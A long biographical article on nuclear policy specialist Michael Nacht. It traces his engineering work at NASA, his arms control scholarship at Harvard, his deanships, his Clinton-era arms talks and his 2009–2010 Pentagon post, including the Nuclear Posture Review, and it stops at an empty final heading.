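# Michael Nacht: a career in nuclear scholarship, government and university leadership

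## Education and the sequence of his posts

Michael Nacht (born September 1, 1942, in New York City) is an American specialist in nuclear weapons policy. He began as an engineer at NASA, retrained as a political scientist, and from 1973 alternated between universities and the federal government. He has taught at Harvard, the University of Maryland and the University of California, Berkeley. He took part in arms talks with Russia and China under President Clinton and served as an Assistant Secretary of Defense under President Obama.

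Nuclear policy draws on all of this training. It takes engineering to judge whether a missile will reach its target or a silo will survive an attack, and an understanding of politics to judge how a rival government will react. Proposals must still get through budgets, legislatures and negotiations before they become policy. Nacht studied engineering before politics and had spent about twenty years in universities when he took his first senior government post.

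Most of his work concerns deterrence and arms control. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect failure or unacceptable harm. The US nuclear arsenal is the usual example, since any government considering an attack on the United States must take nuclear retaliation into account. At a July 2009 hearing where Nacht also testified, Thomas D'Agostino, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, spoke of keeping the stockpile "safe, secure and reliable to deter any adversary" and of extending its protection to allies. The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Addressing a New Generation of Threats from Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2010).

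Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on how states deploy and inspect them, meant to lower the risk of war or the damage it would do. Nacht worked on one example, the talks that the United States held with Russia in the 1990s on reducing nuclear arsenals. Arms control needs the other side's consent, whereas a government can try to deter on its own by building forces and keeping them ready.

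### Five degrees, 1963 to 1973

Nacht left Christopher Columbus High School in the Bronx in 1959 and earned a bachelor's degree in aeronautics and astronautics from New York University in 1963. He received a master's in statistics from Case Western Reserve University, in Cleveland, in 1966, and another from New York University in 1969 in operations research, the mathematical study of how to plan and allocate resources. He then studied political science, earning a master's from the New School for Social Research in New York in 1970 and a doctorate from Columbia University in 1973.

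He had three technical degrees before he earned one in politics. He received his operations research and New School degrees only a year apart, so he may well have been studying for both at once.

The best source on Nacht's education is the biographical form he filed in 2009 as a nominee for a Pentagon post. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2010) printed it on pages 553 to 555 of S. Hrg. 111-362, a volume on the 2009 nominations. Nacht supplied the information himself, but the form carries more weight than a faculty web page because a nominee has good reason to be accurate with the senators who are about to vote on the appointment.

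Other accounts add little. The White House released a short biography when it announced the nomination, and Inside Defense, a trade news service, reprinted it. The biography confirms the New York University bachelor's degree and the Columbia doctorate but gives no years and omits the three master's degrees. Academic Influence's *Michael Nacht*, a profile on a website about scholars, lists all five degrees with their years, but its wording matches another online biography, so it is a copy and not independent confirmation.

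### Wind-tunnel tests for NASA

According to the White House biography, Nacht began his career at NASA in missile aerodynamics, the study of how air flows around a missile and what forces it exerts. He and Richard Greene, a colleague at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, investigated whether the insulation on a rocket stage would start to flutter during ascent. They reported the work in a technical memorandum, *Panel Flutter Studies of Boost-Vehicle Full-Scale Flight Insulation Panels*.

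The stage was Centaur, which flew on top of an Atlas rocket and burned liquid hydrogen. Air friction heated the tank during the climb, and without insulation too much of the hydrogen would have boiled away. Engineers wrapped the tank in four long insulation panels, bolted edge to edge, which the rocket threw off to save weight once it had left the denser atmosphere. Only the rear ends of the panels were fastened to the vehicle, and tension alone held the rest against the tank.

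That arrangement raised the danger of flutter, a vibration sustained by the airflow. When a thin panel bends slightly, the bend changes the air pressure over its surface. Under some conditions the changed pressure pushes in time with the movement, and the vibration grows, which can crack the panel or tear it loose. On Centaur, a whole panel might flutter if it lost contact with the tank. The last 16 inches and a hollow ridge that carried wiring never touched the tank, so they might flutter too.

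Nacht and Greene first tried to predict the outcome from published research. Engineers had a dimensionless number that compares a panel's stiffness, thickness and length with the speed and dynamic pressure of the air, and they expected flutter when it was below a critical value. Dynamic pressure is the pressure due to the air's motion, and it rises with density and the square of speed.

The method suited flat sheets of metal, whereas the Centaur panels were curved sandwiches, with an inch of foam-filled fiberglass honeycomb between two skins 0.015 inch thick. Nacht and Greene allowed for the sandwich by calculating its bending stiffness, D, and using the thickness of a solid panel equally hard to bend:

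D = E_o E_i t_s (t_c + t_s)² / [(E_o + E_i)(1 − μ²)]

Here E_o and E_i are the elastic moduli of the outer and inner skins, t_s is the thickness of one skin, t_c is the thickness of the core, and μ is Poisson's ratio, which relates a material's sideways contraction to its stretching. The skins need separate moduli because one faces hot air and the other a very cold tank. Because of the squared term, moving the skins apart with a light core stiffens the panel greatly and adds little weight.

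Nacht and Greene had no good way to allow for the panels' curvature. Earlier tests on curved metal panels had found a critical value 35 percent lower than for flat ones, but those panels had different proportions and loads. Nacht and Greene therefore kept the flat-panel value, 0.32, and also left out the support the tank gives the panel. Both choices made the estimate pessimistic. By that estimate, the panels were liable to flutter at the lower supersonic speeds, both in the wind tunnel and in flight.

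The experiment used two full-size panels, each 189 inches long and 86.75 inches wide. The engineers mounted them one at a time in the center's 10-by-10-foot supersonic wind tunnel. Liquid nitrogen kept the tank beneath at around −315 degrees Fahrenheit. The team ran the tunnel at Mach 2.0 to 3.5 (two to three and a half times the speed of sound), with dynamic pressures from 200 to 700 pounds per square foot, and varied the tension in the panel from 70 to 135 pounds per inch. They held the pressure difference across the panel near zero, where flutter starts most easily, and worked from the safest settings toward the most dangerous. Ten small steel beams with strain gauges recorded any movement of the panel against the tank, and high-speed film covered the parts of the panel that stood clear of the tank.

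Neither panel fluttered at any setting, and the gauges picked up no significant vibration. But the tunnel reached only 78.5 percent at Mach 2.0, and 83.7 percent at Mach 3.0, of the highest dynamic pressure that the engineers expected on an Atlas-Centaur launch. Nacht and Greene therefore ruled out a flutter problem only "under the conditions tested".

The memorandum also helps to date his time at NASA, for which the biographies give no years. Its closing page is dated November 28, 1966. He received his statistics degree that year from a university in the same city, so he probably studied while working at Lewis. NASA's online catalogue lists the memorandum as Greene and Nacht (1967), with the authors in alphabetical order, and gives its publication date as August 1967. The work was on a space launcher, so on this evidence "missile aerodynamics" does not refer to weapons design.

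### Posts from NASA to the Pentagon

The fullest dated list of Nacht's academic posts comes from the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), on whose council he sat. CCST also lists three periods of government service, at NASA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and the Pentagon. ACDA was an independent US agency until 1999, when it became part of the State Department. A later author biography from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other global risks, also covers his years at Berkeley and the Pentagon.

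| Years | Employer | Post | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s; there in November 1966 | NASA, Lewis Research Center | Engineer in aerodynamics | Nacht and Greene |
| 1973–1984 | Harvard University, Kennedy School of Government | Associate professor of public policy; associate director of the Center for Science and International Affairs | CCST |
| 1986–1994 | University of Maryland, School of Public Affairs | Professor and dean | CCST |
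| 1994–1997 | ACDA | Assistant director for strategic and Eurasian affairs | Inside Defense |
| From 1998 | University of California, Berkeley, Goldman School of Public Policy | Professor; dean until 2008 | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists; CCST |
| 2009–2010 | US Department of Defense | Assistant Secretary of Defense for Global Strategic Affairs | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |

CCST gives one pair of years for two Harvard titles. Nacht received his doctorate only in 1973, so he may have been promoted to associate professor partway through that period.

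None of these biographies accounts for 1984 to 1986, between Harvard and Maryland, or 1997 to 1998, between ACDA and Berkeley. Because they give only calendar years, the first gap could have lasted anywhere from one year to nearly three. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, published his book *The Age of Vulnerability* in 1985, but that does not show that he worked there. The second gap may not exist, since he could have left ACDA in December 1997 and started at Berkeley in January 1998.

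He also did part-time government advisory and consulting work while he was a professor. According to his White House biography, he served a three-year term on the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers to the Defense Department, where he chaired panels on counterterrorism and on countering the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He also consulted for Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. The biography gives no years for the committee term or for the start of the consulting.

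### Errors and disagreements in the biographies

Nacht became an Assistant Secretary of Defense in 2009, more than seven years after the September 11 attacks, though a widely circulated account implies that the attacks led to his appointment. The U.S. Senate dates his nomination to April 20, 2009. According to the Congressional Record (2009), he testified at his confirmation hearing on April 28 and was appointed on May 18. He served under Robert Gates, who did not become defense secretary until December 2006.

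Nacht's nomination seems to have been part of President Obama's effort to fill the senior civilian posts at the Pentagon, three months after taking office. On the same day in April, the Senate also received nominations for secretary and under secretary of the Navy and for general counsel of the Army. Nacht's earlier part-time advisory work on terrorism may have helped to qualify him, but it was a separate role.

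CCST describes him as a missile aerodynamicist "in the early days of the U.S. manned space flight program". The dates agree, since NASA was flying astronauts in the mid-1960s, but the Centaur memorandum has nothing to do with astronauts. CCST's phrase is a better guide to when he worked at NASA than to what he did there.

Totals for his publications differ too. An older tally lists five books and 70 journal articles, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits him with six books and more than 80 articles and book chapters. CCST's biography, from about 2011, also comes to five books. These totals need not conflict, because the Bulletin's biography includes a book from December 2021, and its figure for shorter works includes book chapters, which the older tally leaves out.

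The biographies also differ on the Distinguished Public Service award that Nacht received from the Defense Department. *Michael Nacht*, a profile from cPASS, a research center at the University of California, San Diego, calls it "the highest civilian honor". CCST calls it the department's highest honor for a non-career civilian, someone from outside the permanent civil service. CCST's description is preferable because it specifies the department and who is eligible, while the cPASS wording could be mistaken for a claim about the highest civilian honor in the country.

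## What he published at Harvard and Maryland

At Harvard and then Maryland, Nacht wrote about the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, and about how American colleges dealt with foreign students and foreign countries. He studied the second subject with Craufurd Goodwin, an economist at Duke University.

### Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs

Paul Doty, the center's founder, was a Harvard biochemist who had worked on the atomic bomb as a young man. He traveled to Russia 42 times to build ties with Soviet scientists, according to Harvard Kennedy School, and advised three presidents on nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s he saw that universities were not teaching arms control, according to the Belfer Center's *Our History* (the center took the Belfer name in 1997). Doty believed that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attack,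 a view that many American and Soviet officials did not share early in the Cold War, according to the Harvard Gazette (2015).

The Ford Foundation, whose president was McGeorge Bundy, provided the money. Dorothy Zinberg, who ran the center's seminars, recalled that other scholars courted Bundy at meetings in Aspen while Doty said little, and that Bundy was impressed. The program opened in 1973 inside an older Harvard institute. A $4 million Ford grant later endowed it, and in July 1978 it became the Kennedy School's first research center, according to the Belfer Center's *Overview*.

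Nacht was one of the first fellows. He told the story of his first day during a 2010 dinner, which the Belfer Center transcribed as *Paul Doty 90th Birthday Celebration*. Doty and other examiners chose him in December 1972 and told him to report at 9 a.m. on July 1, 1973. He found the door locked. A librarian let him in, but she had never heard of him or the center, and Doty was in Europe for three weeks. July 1 was a Sunday that year, so Nacht may have embellished the story or misremembered the date. He also mentioned working in the private sector after his time as an engineer, which his official biographies leave out.

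Those biographies also give his Harvard titles but don't show that he rose in stages. The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* lists him as a lecturer and assistant director, and he was an associate professor a year later. The center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1980-1981* lists him as associate director in place of Albert Carnesale, who had helped negotiate the first US-Soviet agreements on strategic arms.

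Nacht and Carnesale taught the center's undergraduate course, "Technology, War, and Peace", which enrolled 58 students in the fall of 1978 and covered events from the making of the atomic bomb to the arms talks then under way. But Doty and his colleagues cared most about training specialists. In June 1982 Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, reported in the Harvard student newspaper that about 35 percent of the center's research fellows went on to work in Washington (*The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School*). Nacht told him that the center's people had had "a fairly significant impact on government", though he and Doty admitted that it was hard to trace a particular policy to a university center.

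Martin Sherwin, a historian of the arms race, told Blinken that some such institutions tried too hard "to find creative uses for nuclear weapons". Blinken placed the Harvard center between those institutions and the serious critics of government policy, a little closer to the critics. Nacht said it was considered "quite dovish by the hawks and quite hawkish by the doves", which he thought gave it credibility.

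### The journal *International Security*

Doty also wanted to start a scholarly journal, although colleagues warned him that few people would buy it. *International Security* first appeared in the summer of 1976, with Nacht as a founding co-editor. Doty had rejected advice to call it "National Security" because "Paul was not a nationalist", as Nacht explained in the Belfer Center's *Paul Doty's Legacy Lives on Through Influential Journal*.

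The journal had more than 3,000 subscribers by the spring of 1978, and MIT Press took over publication that July. Two years later the journal had about 4,000 subscribers, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1979-1980*. Early contributors included Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary, and Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who took a much darker view of Soviet intentions than most supporters of arms control. The editors defined security broadly enough to publish on population and energy as well as weapons. The annual reports credit the editors as a group, so Nacht's share in these choices is unclear.

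### What held the nuclear stalemate in place

A nuclear stalemate exists when each side could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither gains by striking. Nacht's fullest early account of it is "The New Nuclear Debate: Sense or Nonsense?", which he wrote with Ted Greenwood for the July 1974 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Senator Edmund Muskie (1974), in *Counterforce Strategy*, called the article excellent and had it reprinted in the Congressional Record.

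Greenwood and Nacht were responding to James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, who wanted the president to have choices other than a massive strike on Soviet cities. Schlesinger also wanted more accurate missiles with larger warheads. His critics feared that smaller options would make nuclear war easier to contemplate, and that missiles able to destroy Soviet silos would look like preparation for a first strike.

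The article treats these as separate questions. It sorts attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, known as counterforce attacks, by what they are meant to achieve:

- A limited attack destroys a selected part of the enemy's forces.
- A substantial attack destroys more of them, but leaves the enemy able to do about as much damage as before.
- An extensive attack tries to reduce that damage.
- A disarming first strike tries to eliminate retaliation altogether.

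Greenwood and Nacht argued that the United States could already carry out limited and substantial attacks. They thought neither country could disarm the other, or even reduce the retaliation by much, unless the size of the arsenals changed drastically. Each had bombers, missiles in silos and missiles on submarines, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them. The attacker also could not be sure the silos would still be full when its warheads arrived, because the other side might launch on warning. Greenwood and Nacht wanted the president to keep that option but rejected any system that would launch automatically.

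They therefore recommended what they called restrained options. The government should plan for small nuclear attacks as well as all-out ones, make its missiles quicker to retarget, and improve communications with its submarines, all of which would be fairly cheap. It should not build larger missiles or pursue greater accuracy, which would cost a great deal, add little military capability, and make Soviet leaders fear for their silos.

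Schlesinger's supporters also defended the new weapons as something the United States could trade away in negotiations. Greenwood and Nacht replied that a weapons program gathers domestic supporters as it advances, so a system begun as a bargaining chip may end up deployed. They also questioned the usual precedent, the 1972 Soviet agreement to limit offensive weapons. Officials believed the threat to build an American missile defense had won that agreement, but Greenwood and Nacht suggested that Moscow may have wanted Western technology and trade, or may have planned to stay within the limits anyway.

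They responded to the fear that flexible plans would make nuclear war more likely by arguing that leaders usually go to war because of judgments about political will, and seldom because of the details of their weapons. They also argued that almost thirty years without a nuclear attack had created a strong inhibition against using the weapons. They conceded that nobody could prove the point either way.

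### Why vulnerable missiles tempt an attacker

A simple calculation shows why silos caused so much worry. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Nacht. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles, all in silos, and a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker must fire all 100 to destroy about 80 silos, leaving it with no missiles and its victim with about 20. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo by firing only 20 missiles. Each silo then has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving, so about four of the victim's missiles remain.

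| Assumptions | Missiles the attacker fires | Attacker's warheads left | Victim's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, one aimed at each silo | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Ten warheads per missile, two aimed at each silo | 20 | 800 | 40 |
| As above, but the first explosion always disables the second warhead | 20 | 800 | 200 |
| Ten warheads per missile, two aimed at each silo; the victim also has 300 warheads on hidden submarines | 20 | 800 | 340 |

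With ten warheads per missile, striking first gives an advantage in this narrow sense, and both governments can make the same calculation. A country that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early, a danger that Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* also describes.

The last two rows correspond to points in the 1974 article, where Greenwood and Nacht report analysts' findings that dust and blast from the first explosions could damage or deflect the warheads that followed. Submarines matter more than this effect. The attacker has gained very little if it still faces 340 warheads, so Greenwood and Nacht saw no reason to fire vulnerable land-based missiles first.

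Nitze, who contributed to Nacht's journal, was not reassured. *The Nitze Scenario*, from Cornell University Press, recounts that from 1975 he worried that the Soviet Union would build enough of its large SS-18 missiles to destroy every American Minuteman, the main US land-based missile. He was thinking of a crisis as much as a war, because an American president who knew that the Minuteman force could be lost might back down, as Soviet leaders had over Cuba in 1962.

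The submarines only partly answer Nitze, because a president might hesitate to use them against cities for fear of a similar attack in return. Greenwood and Nacht accepted that frightened leaders might ignore the logic of the situation, but they drew the opposite lesson to Nitze's and urged restraint to avoid frightening Moscow. The two sides disagreed about how leaders would behave under pressure, and counting warheads can't settle that question.

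### From the 1974 article to *The Age of Vulnerability*

Nacht soon sounded less confident about arms control. Doty, Nacht and Carnesale (October 1976) wrote in *The Race To Control Nuclear Arms* that the race to control strategic weapons "is being lost". US-Soviet talks had stalled while new weapons approached deployment, and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries seemed to have resumed. Some observers blamed the stalled talks for that spread, and the article called for a major change of approach to address both problems together.

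In 1978–79 Nacht led a working group at the center on the vulnerability of land-based missiles, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1978-1979*. Its members wrote papers on the history of the American missile force and the threat to it, then examined possible remedies, including relying more on submarines, negotiating limits, defending the missiles, carrying them on aircraft and launching them while under attack. They also considered leaving the force as it was, which was close to what Nacht had favored in 1974.

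*The Age of Vulnerability: Threats to the Nuclear Stalemate* followed in 1985. According to the Brookings Institution's catalogue description (1985), Nacht argues that seven developments threatened to disrupt the stalemate between the United States and the Soviet Union. The description does not list the developments or his remedies. Philip Dyer (1986) reviewed the book for a journal of the American Political Science Association, and Rodney Jones (1986) reviewed it for the *Naval War College Review*.

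In 1974 Nacht had mostly explained why the nuclear stalemate was hard to upset, but in 1985 he devoted a whole book to what might upset it. That brought him closer to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who warned in his 1959 essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror", reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that deterrence did not follow automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons. (Nacht had adapted the title for his 1975 article "The Delicate Balance of Error".) The shift does not mean he had abandoned his earlier view. A stalemate can be under threat without either side being able to win a nuclear war, and in the 1974 article he had already urged the government to watch for technical advances that might change the balance.

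### The studies of higher education with Goodwin

By then Nacht had begun publishing with Goodwin. Their first report was *Absence of Decision* (1983), subtitled *A Report on Policy Formation and the Lack Thereof*. Its main complaint was that American colleges and universities were enrolling foreign students without having worked out a policy on them. The report was the first in a research series from the Institute of International Education, a nonprofit that runs student exchanges.

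In 1984 they published a study of how an American education affected foreign students afterward, with a focus on Brazil. They followed it in 1986 with a study of the decline in skills among professionals in poorer countries who had trained abroad. *Abroad and Beyond* (1988) was about American education overseas.

*Missing the Boat: The Failure to Internationalize American Higher Education* (1991) asked why American higher education had not become more international. Judging by its chapter titles, which Academic Influence lists, the book covers who goes abroad and who does not, what individuals gain and lose by going, campus attitudes and obstacles, followed by case studies. An appendix lists the institutions visited, so Goodwin and Nacht evidently gathered at least part of their evidence on campuses.

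Campus visits produce a different kind of evidence from Nacht's work on strategy. A researcher can ask administrators why they have no policy on foreign students, compare their answers with what the college does, and return later to see whether anything has changed. Visits can show how a problem arises, but researchers cannot use them to estimate how common it is nationally unless the campuses are representative.

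No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nuclear strategists have no comparable cases to study. Greenwood and Nacht acknowledged this "absence of empirical evidence" in 1974. They could show that a disarming strike would fail if submarines stayed hidden and enough weapons survived, but not how a frightened president or Soviet leader would act.

The education studies may also have found more readers among scholars. Academic Influence lists what appear to be citation counts of 80 for *Abroad and Beyond* and 68 for *Missing the Boat*, compared with 11 for the 1974 article and 4 for *The Age of Vulnerability*. These are rough figures from an automated list that includes a Veterans Administration report on prosthetics, which is unlikely to be his. They also don't count readers in government such as Muskie.

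### Dean at Maryland

Nacht was dean of Maryland's School of Public Affairs from 1986 to 1994. CCST does not describe what he did in the role, so there is no basis for crediting him with any particular change at the school. He had some scholarly interest in the work, having published a piece in 1983 on whether public management exists and how to do it.

While he was dean, Nacht published both of the later books with Goodwin and several pieces on relations between the United States and Japan, a subject he had taken up at Harvard. He also returned to arms control in 1991 and 1992, when the collapse of the Soviet Union removed one side of the stalemate he had studied since 1974.

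## His government work in official records

### Arms talks with Russia and China

Nacht joined ACDA in 1994, when the United States was still working out how to reduce the nuclear forces the Soviet Union had left behind. According to the White House biography that Inside Defense reprinted, he led the agency's work on reduction talks with Russia and started nuclear arms control talks with China. He also took part in five of President Clinton's summits, four with Boris Yeltsin of Russia and one with Jiang Zemin of China.

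The biography credits him with leading ACDA's part of the work, not the whole American side. The White House, the State Department and the Defense Department also helped set the American position in arms talks.

Two treaties with Russia had not yet taken effect when he arrived. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. It could not take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had inherited Soviet weapons, agreed to become non-nuclear states. Ukraine was the last to do so, and START I came into force at a summit in Budapest in December 1994. This was the clearest success of his years at ACDA. But Clinton, Yeltsin and Ukraine's president had agreed on the main terms that January, so Nacht may have arrived too late for the hardest part.

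START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. It would have cut the United States and Russia to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads each and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The ban was meant to address the threat to missile silos, which Nacht had studied at Harvard.

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996, but the Russian parliament delayed ratifying it. Russia kept most of its warheads on the kind of missile the treaty banned, so it would have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to match the American total. Russian legislators also objected to NATO's plans to admit Eastern European countries and to American work on missile defense.

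Clinton and Yeltsin tried to rescue START II at Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed to give Russia until the end of 2007 to carry out the cuts, and set a target of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads for a START III, which would have spared Russia much of the new building. But talks on START III would begin only once START II was in force. The Russian parliament attached conditions when it finally approved START II in 2000, the United States never met them, and neither treaty took effect. The two presidents had endorsed a separate plan in Moscow in May 1995 to exchange figures on warheads and bomb material, but it stalled within the year.

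The talks with China produced no limit on either country's weapons. China had a far smaller arsenal, and its officials had long said that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. China stopped nuclear testing in 1996 and signed the treaty banning tests, but that treaty was negotiated at a multinational conference in Geneva, so it is not evidence of what Nacht's talks achieved.

The biography does not list the summits he attended, and Clinton and Yeltsin met more than four times between 1994 and 1997. The meeting with Jiang was probably the Washington summit of October 1997, where China gave assurances that it would not start new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Nacht would have attended as an adviser, so his attendance shows that he had access to the negotiations but not that he shaped the results.

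### Advice to the Defense Department

The Defense Department set up the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee in the late 1990s, so Nacht's three-year term must have come after he left ACDA, most likely while he was at Berkeley. The panels he chaired reported to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, but the department did not have to follow their advice. According to the same biography, he also gave testimony to Congress on several topics, including arms control and the job market for scientists.

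### Seventeen days from nomination to confirmation

Nacht was nominated on April 20, 2009, and appeared before the Armed Services Committee eight days later. The Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2009) lists the seven other nominees who appeared with him, including those for secretary and under secretary of the Navy. Much of the hearing was about ships.

Senators Jim Webb of Virginia and Bill Nelson of Florida argued over a plan to base a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier in Florida until Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and John McCain, its senior Republican, stepped in. The committee heard from Nacht and the three others on the second panel only after that, according to Inside Defense. Levin ended by promising to move "quickly". The committee published the hearing in the same volume as Nacht's biographical form.

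The Senate Armed Services Committee reported Nacht's nomination to the full Senate on May 6, according to the Congressional Record index entry *Committee on Armed Services (Senate)*. It also approved four other civilian nominations and 296 military ones, though Inside Defense gives no vote count. The two Navy nominees had to wait until May 14.

The Senate confirmed Nacht on May 7. Harry Reid, the majority leader, asked for unanimous consent to confirm a long list of nominees together, including dozens of generals and admirals, and nobody objected (Congressional Record, 2009).

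Nacht's confirmation was "unanimous" only in a procedural sense. The Senate held no recorded vote, and a single objection would have stopped Reid's request. No senator objected that afternoon, but this does not mean that every senator voted for him or was in the chamber. The formal list in the Congressional Record (2009) adds the condition that the nominees agree to respond when Senate committees ask them to testify.

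Some sources date Nacht's start to May 7, 2009, and others to May 18, because confirmation and appointment are separate steps. He left on May 20, 2010.

### The Pentagon portfolio

Nacht was the first Assistant Secretary of Defense for Global Strategic Affairs. The Bush administration had created a post with a similar name in 2008, but its holder dealt with matters such as drug trafficking, detainees and cooperation with allies. The Obama administration renamed the post and gave it responsibility for nuclear forces, missile defense, space and cyber policy.

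Madelyn Creedon, who was nominated to succeed Nacht, told the Senate committee in written answers that the assistant secretary advises the secretary of defense on nuclear weapons, missile defense, countering weapons of mass destruction, space and cyberspace, "at the direction of" the under secretary for policy (Creedon, 2011). Nacht therefore had a very wide remit but worked two levels below Robert Gates, the defense secretary. The under secretary at the time was Michèle Flournoy, and her principal deputy was James Miller.

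Congress had ordered reviews of nuclear policy, missile defense and space, and Nacht's part of the Pentagon was responsible for all three. The administration made its main missile defense decision early, in September 2009, when Obama canceled a plan to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. He chose smaller interceptors instead, based first on ships and later on land.

The Ballistic Missile Defense Review followed in February 2010. It committed the United States to defending its territory against a small attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran, and to testing new systems realistically before deploying them. The administration did not try to build a shield against Russia's or China's full arsenal. A defense that could stop most of the missiles that survived a first strike would give the attacker some hope of escaping retaliation, which would weaken the nuclear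 stalemate, the subject of *The Age of Vulnerability*.

Work on space and cyber policy was less complete when he left. The Pentagon had sent Congress only an interim report on space, and the full space strategy came out in February 2011. In June 2009, Gates had ordered the creation of Cyber Command to defend military networks and prepare attacks on enemy networks. Nacht's office led policy for the new command and work on the department's cyber strategy. Cyber Command began operating on May 21, 2010, the day after he left, and the cyber strategy came out in 2011. He later worked at Berkeley on a question that arose from his portfolio, known as cross-domain deterrence, which is whether a threat in one field can deter an attack in another.

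### The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review

A Nuclear Posture Review sets the role, size and declared purposes of US nuclear forces. Congress had required this one in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2008, and the Obama administration published it on April 6, 2010. Two days later Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev of Russia signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The best account of the argument over the review is the House Armed Services Committee's hearing of April 14, printed as *The United States Nuclear Weapons Policy and Force Structure* (2010).

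The largest change was in declared policy, which is what a government says about when it would use nuclear weapons. Since 1978 the United States had promised not to use them against most countries that had none. But officials had also hinted that a chemical or biological attack might bring nuclear retaliation. They called this "calculated ambiguity", and hoped that the possibility of a nuclear response would make attackers more cautious.

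The administration gave up much of that ambiguity. It promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear country that belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and was meeting its non-proliferation obligations. The promise held even if the country used chemical or biological weapons, as the first row of this table shows.

| Who attacks or assists an attack | Declared US policy after April 2010 |
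|---|---|
| A non-nuclear country in good standing under the NPT, using chemical or biological weapons | A "devastating" conventional response, with leaders and commanders held personally responsible. No nuclear response, though the United States could revise this if biological weapons became more dangerous |
| A country not in compliance, such as Iran or North Korea | Nuclear weapons still help to deter nuclear, conventional, chemical and biological attacks |
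| A nuclear power such as Russia or China | The same as for countries not in compliance |
| A state or group that helps terrorists get or use weapons of mass destruction | The United States will hold it "fully accountable", by means left open |

Howard McKeon, the committee's senior Republican, thought the new policy would weaken deterrence and called its wording muddled. The administration had made a promise, reserved the right to change it, and signaled that it hoped one day to rule out nuclear threats against chemical and biological attacks. He asked what the country gained in exchange.

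Miller, who testified for the Pentagon, said the policy was meant to make clear the benefits of complying with the NPT and the potential consequences of violating it. The United States would not use nuclear weapons against a country that gave them up and kept its word, but this promise did not cover Iran or North Korea. He cited conventional forces as the deterrent to chemical attacks, and the right to revise the promise as protection against future biological weapons.

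McKeon's two complaints conflict, because removing the exception for biological weapons would have made the promise clearer but given up more of the ambiguity he wanted to keep. The underlying disagreement was over whether the threat of conventional retaliation deters a chemical or biological attack as well as the possibility of nuclear retaliation does. Neither man offered evidence on this in his opening statement, and evidence would be hard to find, since the absence of an attack doesn't show whether one was deterred or never planned.

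McKeon raised several other objections:

- Obama had already ordered a study of cuts below the New START limits, before anyone could see how the treaty worked.
- Russian leaders were suggesting that they might leave the treaty if the United States expanded its missile defenses.
- A smaller arsenal had to be highly reliable, which required years of investment. The ban on developing new warheads would also make it harder to attract good engineers.
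- More than 30 countries relied on American nuclear protection, and some might build their own weapons if they lost confidence in it.
- Nothing yet showed that American cuts would persuade Iran, North Korea, India or Pakistan to show restraint.

Miller addressed some of these issues in his opening statement. He described the fiscal 2011 budget requests as the first installments of a long-term effort to maintain the arsenal, and listed reassuring allies among the review's five objectives. He conceded that a world without nuclear weapons might not come "in our lifetimes". His answer on funding depended on later Congresses continuing to provide it, and he gave no reason in the statement for going below the New START limits.

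Ike Skelton, the Democratic chairman, defended the review by pointing to a bipartisan commission whose findings William Perry and James Schlesinger had presented a year earlier. He said the review struck exactly the balance that the two former defense secretaries had recommended between deterrence and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1974, Greenwood and Nacht had opposed Schlesinger's plans for new missiles when he was defense secretary.

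The decisions about weapons were more conservative than the change in declared policy. The United States would keep its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, but reduce every land-based missile to one warhead, so that an attacker would gain less by destroying a silo. START II would have required this of both countries, but under New START the United States did it by choice, and Russia kept missiles with several warheads.

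The Pentagon also kept the ability to put stored warheads back on its missiles and bombers in case of a technical failure or worsening international relations. This made the cut easier to defend at home but also easier to reverse, which Russian planners would have to take into account.

### Nacht's part in the review

The public documents support a more limited description of Nacht's part in the nuclear review than the "key role" some biographies credit him with. Gates issued the review. Rose Gottemoeller, an assistant secretary of state, led the American delegation that negotiated New START. The witnesses at the House hearing were Miller; Thomas D'Agostino of the nuclear weapons agency; General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces; and Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control. The same four submitted testimony to the Senate committee on April 22, according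 to Inside Defense.

His absence from the two hearings is weak evidence against him, because Miller outranked him and could speak for the whole policy staff. A web page of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy is better evidence in his favor. It describes a nuclear and missile defense office, headed by Brad Roberts, that supported the assistant secretary for global strategic affairs. Roberts's office coordinated the nuclear review and the missile defense review, and supported the talks that led to New START.

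Nacht thus supervised the staff who coordinated the review across the government, a substantial job that can fairly be called a "key role". The documents do not show that he wrote the new promise to non-nuclear states, settled a dispute over it or negotiated any part of the treaty.

### NATO's High Level Group and the Pentagon medal

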